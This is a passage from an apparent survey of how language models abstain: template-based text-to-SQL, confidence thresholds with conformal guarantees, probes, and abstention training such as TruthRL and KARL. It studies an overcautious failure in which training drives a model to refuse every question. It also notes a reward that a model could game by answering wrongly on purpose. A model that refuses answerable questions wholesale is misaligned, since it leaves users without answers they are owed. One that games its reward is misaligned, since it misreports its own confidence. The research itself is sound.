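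With no warning about flaws, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected only 49% of them. When GPT-6.1-Sol was told that a question might contain errors, it detected 72% of the flaws, up from 42%, and still wrote queries for 95.5% of the sound questions. When it was told that the question *was* flawed, it detected 93%, but wrote queries for only 35% of the sound questions. The milder warning therefore helps with little loss on sound questions, though it still leaves more than a quarter of the flaws undetected.

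### What can still go wrong

The design prevents a model from inventing the figure, provided that code inserts it into the reply. Wu allows a model to phrase the reply, and a model that wrote the whole sentence could miscopy the figure. Wu describes the phrasing step as filling in a template, which avoids this problem.

A user can also confirm a question they didn't mean to ask. If somebody asks for profit and the interpreter records it as sales, the grounder will find a valid template for sales, and only a careful reader of the confirmation will catch the mistake. *GROUND* (2026), which studies a similar design, found that rules enforced by software held in every run, but recognizing that a user had asked for an undefined measure still depended on the model. Wu's system also filled gaps from a user's history, so "phone sales yesterday" might become sales in the city the user usually asked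 about. In one of Wu's examples, a user types "phone sales in Riverton" and gets a figure for a particular day with no confirmation shown, so the user has to notice the date in the reply.

The templates can be wrong too. If an author links "third week of the quarter" to the ordinary calendar when the company uses its own fiscal calendar, everyone who asks will confirm a question that looks correct and get the wrong figure. The error is at least consistent, and correcting the template fixes it for everyone.

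Wu discloses no accuracy, coverage or usage figures for the Apple system, and the team never counted how many requests ended in each of the three outcomes. No one has tested the central claim that users are better off with visible abstentions than with wrong answers they can't detect. Wu suggests measuring how often users notice errors in each kind of system.

The system's later history also supports the design less than Wu suggests. Near the end of the project, the team began replacing the templates with an agent, a language model that looks up names and dates with software tools and then writes its own SQL. Wu counts this in the design's favour because the database still did the arithmetic and the agent recorded its steps. But a model that writes the query affects the value the database returns, and Wu's own comparison lists a fluent wrong answer as the agent's typical failure. The team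 kept the arithmetic out of the model but gave up structural abstention, apparently for wider coverage.

### An older system with a guarantee

In *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003) describe PRECISE, a program they built to answer only questions it could guarantee to translate correctly into database queries. They called these questions "semantically tractable". Every word in such a question, apart from filler such as "the", must belong to a term that matches an item in the database, and the matches must be compatible. For example, in "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?", HP could be a company or a computing platform. Unix can only be a platform, and PRECISE uses each database column only once, so HP must be the company.

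Popescu and colleagues proved that PRECISE finds every valid reading of a tractable question and no invalid ones, given its vocabulary and its analysis of the sentence's grammar. If two readings lead to different queries, it prompts the user to choose. It rejected a question about the neighbourhoods of Chicago because its vocabulary lacked the word "neighborhood". By the same rule, a program without "capacity" in its vocabulary would have rejected the question about the shows.

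In tests of several hundred questions for each of three databases, PRECISE answered 97% of the questions about restaurants, 88% about jobs and 77.5% about geography, and made no mistakes. Minock and Everling (2015), in *Replication and Generalization of PRECISE*, rebuilt it from the published descriptions and also found no wrong queries. But their version answered only 162 of 448 geography questions, or 36%, even though they had left out some harder types, such as questions with "most" or "not". Of the 286 rejected questions, 94 lacked a question word such as "which", and 89 had more than one reading.

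The published descriptions were incomplete, so the replication may have been stricter than the original. Minock and Everling talked to Popescu and then built a revised version that did much better, though they hadn't finished evaluating it. The lack of errors is therefore better established than the coverage, though no errors in 162 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. A correct query can also mislead if the database is incomplete. Minock and Everling give the example of a user who asks for George Lucas's films and expects the list to include his student work.

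Companies now use a similar idea called a semantic layer, which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes as a formal mapping between business terms and the database's tables. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) uses one to detect ambiguity by rule. For example, "revenue" is ambiguous if the layer defines two kinds of revenue. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) cites a test by dbt, a semantic layer vendor, in which the semantic layer scored 72.7% overall and a model writing SQL directly scored 64.5%. The layer answered the questions it had been set up for and no others, so most of the points it lost were probably for abstaining.

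### When a model builds the structure

PRECISE and Wu's system both start from an already organized database. *Meet, Compare, or Abstain* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes LatWeave, an attempt to extend structural abstention to ordinary text. A language model first extracts facts from documents and files them by dimensions such as species and habitat, keeping the source text with each fact. A model then translates each question into a search plan, which ordinary code carries out. If the structure holds a whale filed as aquatic, a search for aquatic mammals finds it, but a search for land-dwelling whales finds nothing, so the system abstains.

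Ren and colleagues tested it on several public sets of questions that require combining facts. Their results give the following coverage and risk:

| Test | Questions | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 1,258 | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| HotpotQA | 741 | about 37% | about 55% |
| MuSiQue | 242 | 9.9% | 75% |
| IIRC | 130 | 2.3% | 2 of 3 answers |

Scoring required an exact match with the expected answer, apart from minor formatting differences, so some of these errors may be differences in wording. Still, LatWeave worked well only on the first test, whose questions follow templates. On HotpotQA, an ordinary system that retrieved documents and had a model write the answer got 46.8% of all questions right, while LatWeave got 16.9%. The ordinary system's risk was therefore at most about 53%, so LatWeave gave far fewer answers without making them more reliable. The code follows the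 plan exactly, but a model wrote the plan and extracted the facts.

IIRC is the test of abstention, with 35 questions that the documents can't answer and 95 that they can. LatWeave declined 34 of the 35, which Ren and colleagues report as an abstention accuracy of 97.1%. A program that declined every question would have scored 100% on this measure. LatWeave also declined 93 of the 95 answerable questions, and got one of the remaining two right.

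Ren and colleagues say that LatWeave abstains when a fact is absent from the structure, but for 50 of the 93 questions on which it abstained, the answer was there and the search didn't reach it. They defend some of the abstentions, arguing that the question required a calculation LatWeave doesn't attempt. Even so, an abstention doesn't give the user good evidence that the answer is absent.

### When the lost coverage is worth it

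Wu gives three conditions for using structural abstention: users can't or won't check the query, so they take the answer as fact; their questions repeat a few forms with different details; and a wrong answer is much worse than an abstention. The retail staff met all three, since they couldn't read SQL, asked mostly about sales and stock, and used the figures to make decisions.

TrustSQL gives a way to quantify the third condition. Half of its test questions have no answer in the database, and the designer chooses the penalty c for a wrong answer.

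| | Correct query | Abstention | Wrong query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | 0 | −c |
| Unanswerable question | not possible | 1 | −c |

Suppose a template system receives 100 such questions, 50 of them answerable. It answers 20 correctly and declines the other 80, so it scores 70 whatever the penalty c for a wrong answer. A model that writes its own SQL gets 45 of the answerable questions right and 5 wrong, and it also answers 5 of the unanswerable ones. It scores 90 − 10c, so the template system is better when c is above 2.

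Unlike the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, this one rewards a system for declining an unanswerable question. If u is the probability that a question is unanswerable and q the probability that the query is right, answering earns q − c(1 − q) on average and abstaining earns u. The system should answer when

q > (c + u) ÷ (1 + c)

Since q can't exceed 1 − u, a system facing a penalty of 10 should decline any question with more than a one-in-twelve chance of being unanswerable, however good its SQL. Lee, Chay and colleagues used that penalty to score 14 methods on four sets of questions. Only two of the 56 results beat 50, the score for declining every question, and one of those came from a method that wrote a single correct query and declined the rest. The models were much weaker than today's, but the penalty would still greatly lower the score of any system that often fails to recognize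 unanswerable questions.

Wu argues that structural abstention does not suit a research analyst investigating something odd in data she knows well. Each of her questions depends on the last answer, so nobody can write templates for them in advance. She reads SQL and will check every query, and a list of four other questions she could ask gets in her way. Wu recommends giving the analyst a model that writes SQL. If the questions are too varied for templates but the other two conditions hold, Wu suggests using templates where they fit and a model for the rest, and showing the user which one produced each answer.

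## Withholding answers below a confidence threshold

Selective answering works for any question a model can attempt, while a template system can answer only the questions its authors planned for. Selective answering has four steps.

1. The model writes an answer.
2. A scoring method gives that answer a confidence score.
3. The software compares the score with a threshold.
4. If the score reaches the threshold, the user gets the answer. Otherwise the software withholds it and returns "I don't know" or passes the question to a fallback, such as a person.

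Chow's rule gives the ideal threshold if the score is a true probability of being right, but few scores are. A score that only ranks right answers above wrong ones is still useful, because a designer can test how many errors remain at each threshold. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance.

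### How to score an answer

The confidence score that takes the least computation uses the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as it writes. Zhang and colleagues average the logarithms of these probabilities over the final answer. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, this is equivalent to a typical probability of 0.6, the square root of 0.9 × 0.4. One weakness is that a wrong answer can score highly if the model's reasoning led to it, because each probability depends on everything the model has already written.

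Software can also prompt the model to rate its confidence in an answer, on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A method called P(True) instead shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true. The confidence score is the probability the model assigns to "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

These scores are often too high. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used P(True) to filter the answers that Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, gave to trivia questions. If the scores had been accurate, at most 35% of the released answers would have been wrong at a threshold of 0.65, and at most 15% at a threshold of 0.85. Across the two thresholds, the filter released 71.0% of answers, and 35.7% of those were wrong. The researchers then used 500 questions with known answers to convert the scores into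 more realistic probabilities. With the converted scores, the filter released 20.2% of answers, and 23.0% of those were wrong. The AUROC stayed at 0.779 because the conversion changed the scores' values but not their order.

A third approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, the best-known version, first groups answers that mean the same thing, so "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" count as one. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is

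H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If seven of ten answers name Canberra as Australia's capital, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne, the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed, so low entropy means high confidence. This method takes a lot of computation because the model has to answer each question about ten more times.

The last approach is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. Zhang and colleagues use the activations at the end of the answer. A probe adds almost no computation at run time, but training one requires many answers already marked right or wrong. It also needs access to the activations, which companies that sell models as an online service generally don't provide.

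### Errors that a model repeats

Most of these scores work best when the model's answers to the same question vary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that the model repeats. They asked each question 15 extra times and called an error self-consistent if every answer had the same meaning. The table gives the average AUROC for four open-weight models on two sets of questions.

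| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probes on two models | 0.94 | 0.86 |

On repeated errors, semantic entropy fell from one of the better scores to no better than chance. This is partly by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for the agreement that semantic entropy measures. The other scores also got worse, even though the errors were not selected by what those scores measure. The probe held up best, but its AUROC on repeated errors fell to 0.75 when the researchers trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other.

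Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about the same number, or slightly more, that repeated. If that trend continues, repeated errors will make up a growing share of mistakes, and agreement will become a less useful score. Tan and colleagues tested models from 2024 with up to 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for today's largest models.

A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined its score with that of the first model's probe. Even a second model with three billion parameters improved detection.

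### Whether models act on their own confidence

If a model's activations contain a usable confidence signal, the model itself might be able to use it to determine when to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* with 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. They first made each model answer every question and measured its confidence, then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

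GPT-4o abstained more often on questions where its confidence had been low. It abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%, and each ten-point rise in confidence lowered the abstention rate by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other factor measured, including the difficulty of the question, but it explained only a small part of the variation in when GPT-4o abstained.

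GPT-4o also chose poorly which questions to decline. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, about 40% of those it withheld would have been wrong, compared with 36% if it had withheld answers at random. On a separate set of questions, GPT-4o's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so applying a threshold to them outside the model would probably have worked much better. The prompt may have contributed to the poor choices, because it included a warning that some questions might have no right option, when all of them did.

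To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues subtracted Gemma 3 27B's average activations on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence ones. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, when the model was given new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. This is good evidence that the signal affects behaviour, though the researchers had defined high confidence partly by how little the model favoured abstaining. The intervention mostly changed how many questions Gemma answered and had little effect on how well it chose them, as the risk only went from 40.8% to 46.3%.

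Finally, the researchers told the models to abstain below a stated confidence, as Kalai and colleagues' proposed confidence targets would require. Higher targets produced more abstention, but the models didn't follow the numbers closely. With a target of only 46%, GPT-4o declined half the time when it was 80% confident. Gemma barely responded to the targets until the researchers reworded the instruction.

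Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They gave ten open-weight models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before each model wrote its first token, they compared the strongest token that would begin an answer with the strongest that would begin an abstention. This comparison predicted what the model did next 97.6% of the time. On average, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

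The researchers then attached an adjustable gate to each component of the model and trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question. They pushed all the gates toward open in one run and toward closed in another, and kept the components whose gates resisted, about 5% of a typical model. Components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining acted later and often too weakly to reverse the decision. Making the answering components ten times stronger eliminated nearly all unnecessary abstentions, but the model still answered many unanswerable questions even when the abstaining components were made 1,000 times stronger.

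A small classifier that read these components correctly decided whether to answer 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models themselves. It cut the share of answerable questions declined from 32.0% to 12.7%. The published figures imply a much smaller drop in the share of unanswerable questions answered, from about 30% to 25%. Another probe that read the full activations did nearly as well, with an average AUROC of 0.84 against 0.86, so a designer may not need to find the circuit first. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.53, probably in part because a model can give the same unsupported answer to an unanswerable question every time.

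Nguyen and colleagues studied only whether a question had an answer, so their circuit doesn't explain why a model gets an answerable question wrong. Still, both studies found that the models contained information they used badly, which is a reason to make the final decision about whether to answer outside the model.

### Setting the threshold on held-out questions

To choose a threshold, a designer needs a calibration set of questions with known answers that were not used to train the model or the score. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a method that works with any score. The system answers every calibration question, and the designer counts the errors that each candidate threshold would let through.

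The observed error rate could be low by luck, so the method adds a safety margin. If a threshold releases n answers and k of them are wrong, the simplest upper bound on its true risk is

k/n + √(ln(K/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here K is the number of thresholds tested and δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The margin grows with K because each extra threshold is another chance for a lucky result. Suppose a designer has 2,000 calibration questions, tests five thresholds, and wants a risk of at most 10% with 95% confidence.

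| Threshold | Answers released | Wrong | Observed risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 7.2% |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.80 | 1,300 | 65 | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.70 | 1,500 | 120 | 8.0% | 11.9% |
| 0 | 2,000 | 400 | 20.0% | 23.4% |

The designer should choose 0.80, the lowest threshold with a bound under 10%, which gives 65% coverage. Dong and Shinnou also offer the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, which takes more computation but is tighter here. Under this bound, the risk at a threshold of 0.70 is no more than 9.8%, so the designer could use that threshold instead and raise coverage to 75%.

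The guarantee is that, with at least 95% probability, the calibration set will produce either a threshold whose long-run risk is at most 10% or no threshold at all. It applies to the released answers as a group, not to each answer individually. It also depends on how the calibration labels define an error. In Dong and Shinnou's trivia tests, for example, an answer counted as right if it was similar enough to the reference answer.

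The experiments tested the method on seven older open-weight models, with semantic entropy as the score. At a 10% limit on the trivia questions, coverage under the exact bound ranged from 52% to nearly 100%. At a 5% limit, coverage was at most 72%, and for one model the method found no usable threshold in 99 of 100 trials. The experiments left out the correction for testing many thresholds, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to the results.

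Methods of this kind belong to a family called conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Terven and colleagues point out that an early conformal rule for language models limits the share of all questions, answered or not, that get a wrong answer. A system that answered 100 of 1,000 questions and got 90 of them wrong would meet a 10% limit. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes other methods that limit only the expected error, so an unlucky calibration set can still produce a threshold that lets through too many errors.

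If a model makes too many errors, no method can guarantee that its risk stays within a set limit without abstaining on some questions. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that a method that makes no assumptions about the data must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions, where μ is the model's risk without abstention and α is the limit. For a risk of 20% and a limit of 10%, the minimum is 11%. A perfect confidence score would decline only that many, all of them questions the model would have answered wrongly. The threshold of 0.80 in the example declines 35%.

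Strict error limits also require a lot of labelled data. Even if all the released calibration answers are correct, the exact bound needs at least 29 of them to support a 10% limit with 95% confidence, and at least 299 to support a 1% limit. Testing several thresholds instead of one requires more.

### When the questions change

The guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, and that the model and its settings stay the same. Terven and colleagues tested the effect of changing the source. They converted Qwen3-14B's P(True) scores into probabilities using trivia questions, then applied the same conversion and a threshold of 0.65 to questions that people had typed into Google. The risk was 23.0% on new trivia questions but 63.2% on the Google questions, far above the 35% that the threshold implies.

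Their conversion had no conformal guarantee, but a guarantee based on the trivia questions would not have covered the Google questions either. The true risks were probably lower on both sets, because the automatic grading required an exact match. A reviewer checked 62 answers marked wrong and found that 40 were right, though the sample wasn't representative. A scorer trained on the model's past answers did better, with a risk of 16.2% on the trivia questions, but its risk also rose on the Google questions, to 45.7%.

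A change in the mix of easy and hard questions can push a model's error rate over the limit. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) calibrated small models on school science questions with a 10% limit. After a moderate change in the mix, the standard method exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials, when the target was at most 5%. With a single threshold, a model can meet the limit on average by making few errors on easy questions and many on hard ones, so its error rate exceeds the limit when the share of hard questions grows.

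Salem and colleagues address this by setting a separate threshold for each group of questions. In tests with an unchanged mix of questions, this kept Qwen3-4B within the limit in all 500 trials, but coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8%. Each group also needs enough calibration questions of its own. A law firm that calibrated its assistant on contract questions would need new labelled examples before using it for tax questions.

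### Comparing methods at equal coverage

Abstention training is the alternative to an outside threshold. A single score can't compare the two approaches fairly, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with one model that answers 5% of questions and another that answers 80%.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5% | 80% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 99% | 90% |
| Right, as a share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
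| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |

The first model makes fewer errors and the second gives more right answers, but we can't tell from this which is better at choosing when to abstain. The second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods at equal coverage. Abstention training fixes a model's coverage, so they adjust the threshold for selective answering until both methods give the same number of answers, then compare the risks.

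At equal coverage, a method can have a lower risk for two reasons: it may produce better answers, or it may be better at withholding the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula. As before, r₀ is the risk without abstention, c is coverage and p is rejection precision. Let g be the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it spoiled, divided by the number of answers given. Then

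r = r₀/c − g − p × (1 − c)/c

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, a gate withheld 250 answers, 150 of them wrong, and the risk fell to 6.7%. If training had also corrected 30 of the 50 wrong answers the gate let through, g would be 30 ÷ 750, or 4 percentage points, and the risk would be 2.7%.

Zhang and colleagues first applied the formula to TruthRL, an abstention-training method that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and scores "I don't know" in between. They tested three open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, which the models answered from memory. TruthRL's rejection precision averaged 84.3%. Selective answering reached 59.5% with token probability, 74.8% with P(True) and 84.6% with semantic entropy. An outside threshold on semantic entropy was therefore about as good as TruthRL at choosing what to withhold. TruthRL's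 remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its risk by an average of 5.1 points.

These precisions look high partly because the models were often wrong. On one set of questions, the published figures imply that Qwen2.5-7B got about 80% wrong without abstention, so withholding answers at random would also have had a precision of about 80%. On another set, withholding based on the model's token probabilities had a precision of 44%, compared with about 40% for random withholding.

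### Training for accuracy first

If better answers explain the advantage, a designer could train the model only to answer correctly and use a threshold to decide when it abstains. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the same starting models and training questions. They rewarded right answers, penalized everything else, and then fitted a probe to the trained model. The table gives the average risk at the coverage of each abstention-training method. R-Tuning trains a model on examples labelled sure or unsure. UCPO is a variant of reward-based training that adjusts the value of abstaining during training.

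| Compared with | Abstention training | Probe on the original model | Accuracy training, then probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (three versions) | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A probe on the original model already did better than R-Tuning and UCPO. It beat TruthRL only after the model was trained for accuracy, and even then its risk was only about 1.5 points lower on average, and lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. All of that advantage came from Qwen3-8B, the one model built for reasoning, where the probe's risk was 5.1 points lower. On the other two models its risk was 0.3 points higher on average, so the two approaches were about equal.

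The stronger argument for the outside threshold is that a designer can change it at any time, for example when errors become more harmful. Zhang and colleagues tried to adjust TruthRL's coverage by retraining with three different rewards for abstaining, but coverage moved by less than five points in eight of nine settings. A probe added to a model trained with TruthRL can withhold more answers but can't recover those the model never wrote. At low coverage, this combination sometimes did better than training for accuracy and adding a probe.

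Accuracy training often made Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities, P(True) scores and semantic entropy worse at ranking answers, while a probe refitted after training stayed about as good as before. Anyone who updates a model should therefore refit the score and reset the threshold. The experiments covered only small models and short factual questions. The average risks of 21% to 26% would be far too high for many uses.

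## Training models to say "I don't know"

Abstention training changes what the model writes, unlike a threshold applied outside the model. The first methods used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Most newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and each answer's score makes similar answers more or less likely.

### Learning from relabelled examples

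Two methods from 2024, R-Tuning and Alignment for Honesty, replace the answers to some training questions with "I don't know" and train the model on the result. The designer first has to find the questions that the model can't answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with a version of R-Tuning. For the latter, they had the model answer each training question 256 times and changed its training answer to "I don't know" if every attempt was wrong.

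Training a model to say "I don't know" reduces errors, but it can also greatly reduce the number of right answers. On four sets of factual questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory, R-Tuning lowered its wrong answers from 61.4% of all questions to 11.3%, and its right answers from 22.7% to 9.8%. A model may also start declining other kinds of questions that it could answer before. After R-Tuning on factual questions, one model declined 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test and solved 2.4% of them, down from 83.0% before the training.

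The labels also become outdated, because they describe the model before training and training changes it. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the answers the model gives at each stage.

### How a group of answers becomes an update

TruthRL gives a right answer 1 point, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −1. By the threshold rule for such scores, this favours answering when the model is more than 50% sure. The training algorithm, called GRPO, works on one question at a time. The model writes a group of answers, a second model grades them, and the software gives each answer an advantage:

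advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A separate penalty, the KL term, helps keep the model close to its original behaviour.

Suppose the model tries a question eight times and is right twice, is wrong four times and says "I don't know" twice. The rewards add up to −2, so the average is −0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.83. The reward for a right answer is 1.25 above the average, so its advantage is 1.25 ÷ 0.83 = 1.51. The table compares this with a two-way reward, which gives −1 to anything except a right answer, and adds a harder question that the model never gets right.

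| Group of eight answers | Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 2 "I don't know", 4 wrong | two-way | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 right, 2 "I don't know", 4 wrong | three-way | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 "I don't know", 6 wrong | two-way | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 "I don't know", 6 wrong | three-way | none | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The two-way reward discourages abstaining as strongly as it discourages errors, and it gives the model nothing to learn from the harder question. The three-way reward encourages abstaining in both groups. Wei and colleagues describe groups with at least one right answer as discouraging abstention, but this is true only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, because only then is the average reward above zero and "I don't know" below average.

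### What TruthRL achieved

Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's test questions, with retrieved documents supplied:

| Training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% | 47% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 18.5% | 33.1% | 41% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 40% |
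| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 26% |

TruthRL halved the number of wrong answers and increased the number of right ones. But training with its three-way reward produced fewer right answers than training with the two-way reward, which targets accuracy alone. The share of right answers was 3.7 points lower on CRAG and an average of 7.8 points lower across all four test sets.

The extra abstentions were mostly sensible. On hard questions that almost no method got right, TruthRL's model declined to answer 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while a model trained with the two-way reward got nearly all the questions wrong. On GSM8K, where R-Tuning did so much damage, TruthRL's model solved slightly more problems than before (84.6%) and declined only 2.7%.

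Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the model declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the questions. They conclude that zero is best, but their main score is the share right minus the share wrong, which also gives abstentions zero. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with a reward of zero scores 49.2.

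### Collapse into constant abstention

This training can go wrong, as the harder question in the first table suggests. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used TruthRL's reward to train two models on questions that people had typed into Google, without documents. Early in training, among the groups of responses that affected abstention, the most common kind mixed wrong answers with "I don't know". In such a group, "I don't know" gets a positive advantage whenever the reward for abstaining is higher than the reward for an error. The models therefore learned to abstain before they learned to answer more questions correctly, which Gao and colleagues call the "abstention trap".

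In the worst case, when each update used only 64 questions, the model soon declined every question. It couldn't recover, because all the answers in a group earned the same reward, so there was no above-average answer to learn from.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the KL term fails to prevent this. Let p be the probability that the model answers, and let v be its leaning toward answering, defined so that p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵛ). If v₀ is the original leaning, the force that pulls the model back toward its original behaviour is proportional to

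p(1 − p) × (v − v₀)

The reward's effect on v contains the same factor, p(1 − p), so the reward for good answers also has less effect as the model stops answering. If a model originally answered 88% of the time, the formula gives a pull of about 0.5 when that rate has fallen to 50%. At 0.1%, the pull is only about 0.009, some 56 times weaker, even though the model is much further from where it began.

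Che and colleagues show that collapse requires three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, abstaining must be a separate action, and the model must use shared internal machinery to decide whether to answer different questions. Because of this sharing, what the model learns from hard questions also affects how it treats easy ones. If it could learn a separate decision for each question, it would settle close to the ideal threshold instead.

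To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 easy questions that were not in the training set, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, but the model still got 94% to 97% of those questions right when forced to answer. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. Both results held in all three repetitions, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

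A larger, seven-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates. It started answering again after about 6,000 more, though the researchers ran this test only once. They had also chosen the mixture so that answering everything would lose points. They restricted the first token to a choice between answering and declining, so a model that phrases its own abstentions may behave differently.

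A developer could easily miss a model's collapse into never answering, because the average reward rises throughout, from a negative value when the model guesses badly to zero when it answers nothing. The training chart therefore also needs to show coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

TruthRL may have avoided this problem because its documents let the model earn more reward by answering than by abstaining. Llama began with more right answers than wrong on CRAG, while both models in Gao and colleagues' tests began with more wrong answers. This can't be the whole explanation, since TruthRL also worked for Qwen2.5-7B without documents. Before training, that model got 30.6% of the CRAG questions right and 48.1% wrong.

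### Attempts to prevent it

KARL's reward depends on whether any answer in the group is right. If at least one is, KARL treats the question as within the model's knowledge and gives −1 to both errors and abstentions. If none is, it gives +1 to "I don't know". Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a reward that gives points only for right answers, so groups with no right answer have no effect. The second stage uses the group-dependent reward for every question, to turn the remaining errors into abstentions.

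The mixture in the first stage matters. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only right answers, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies the model sometimes gives.

KARL avoided the collapse, but whether the resulting models are better depends on the cost of an error. These are the results on the Google questions:

| Model | Training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
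|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthRL's reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

Gao and colleagues report a reliability score on which KARL does much better for both models, by 51.3 to 26.0 for Qwen. That score heavily penalizes frequent abstention, giving zero to a model that always abstains. Compared with TruthRL's reward, KARL raised Qwen's right answers by 14.4 points and its wrong answers by 19.1 points. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, a user would be better off with TruthRL's reward with Qwen. With Llama, KARL is the better choice until an error does about one and a half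 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change, keeping TruthRL's reward but adding 1 − 2s to the advantage of each abstention, where s is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. In the earlier group with two right answers and four wrong ones, s is one third, so the advantage of "I don't know" rises from 0.30 to 0.63. If most attempts had been right, it would fall. The method did better than TruthRL on 17 of the 31 test sets in AbstentionBench. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the result is close to chance and comes from a single training run.

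Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. Their model always answers and also reports a confidence c, and the designer applies a threshold to c afterwards. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

The last part, known as the Brier score, is highest on average when c matches the true chance of being right. Used alone, it can reward wrong answers. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.79 on average if it reports 0.3, but it could score a perfect 1 by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0. Setting α above 1 removes this incentive.

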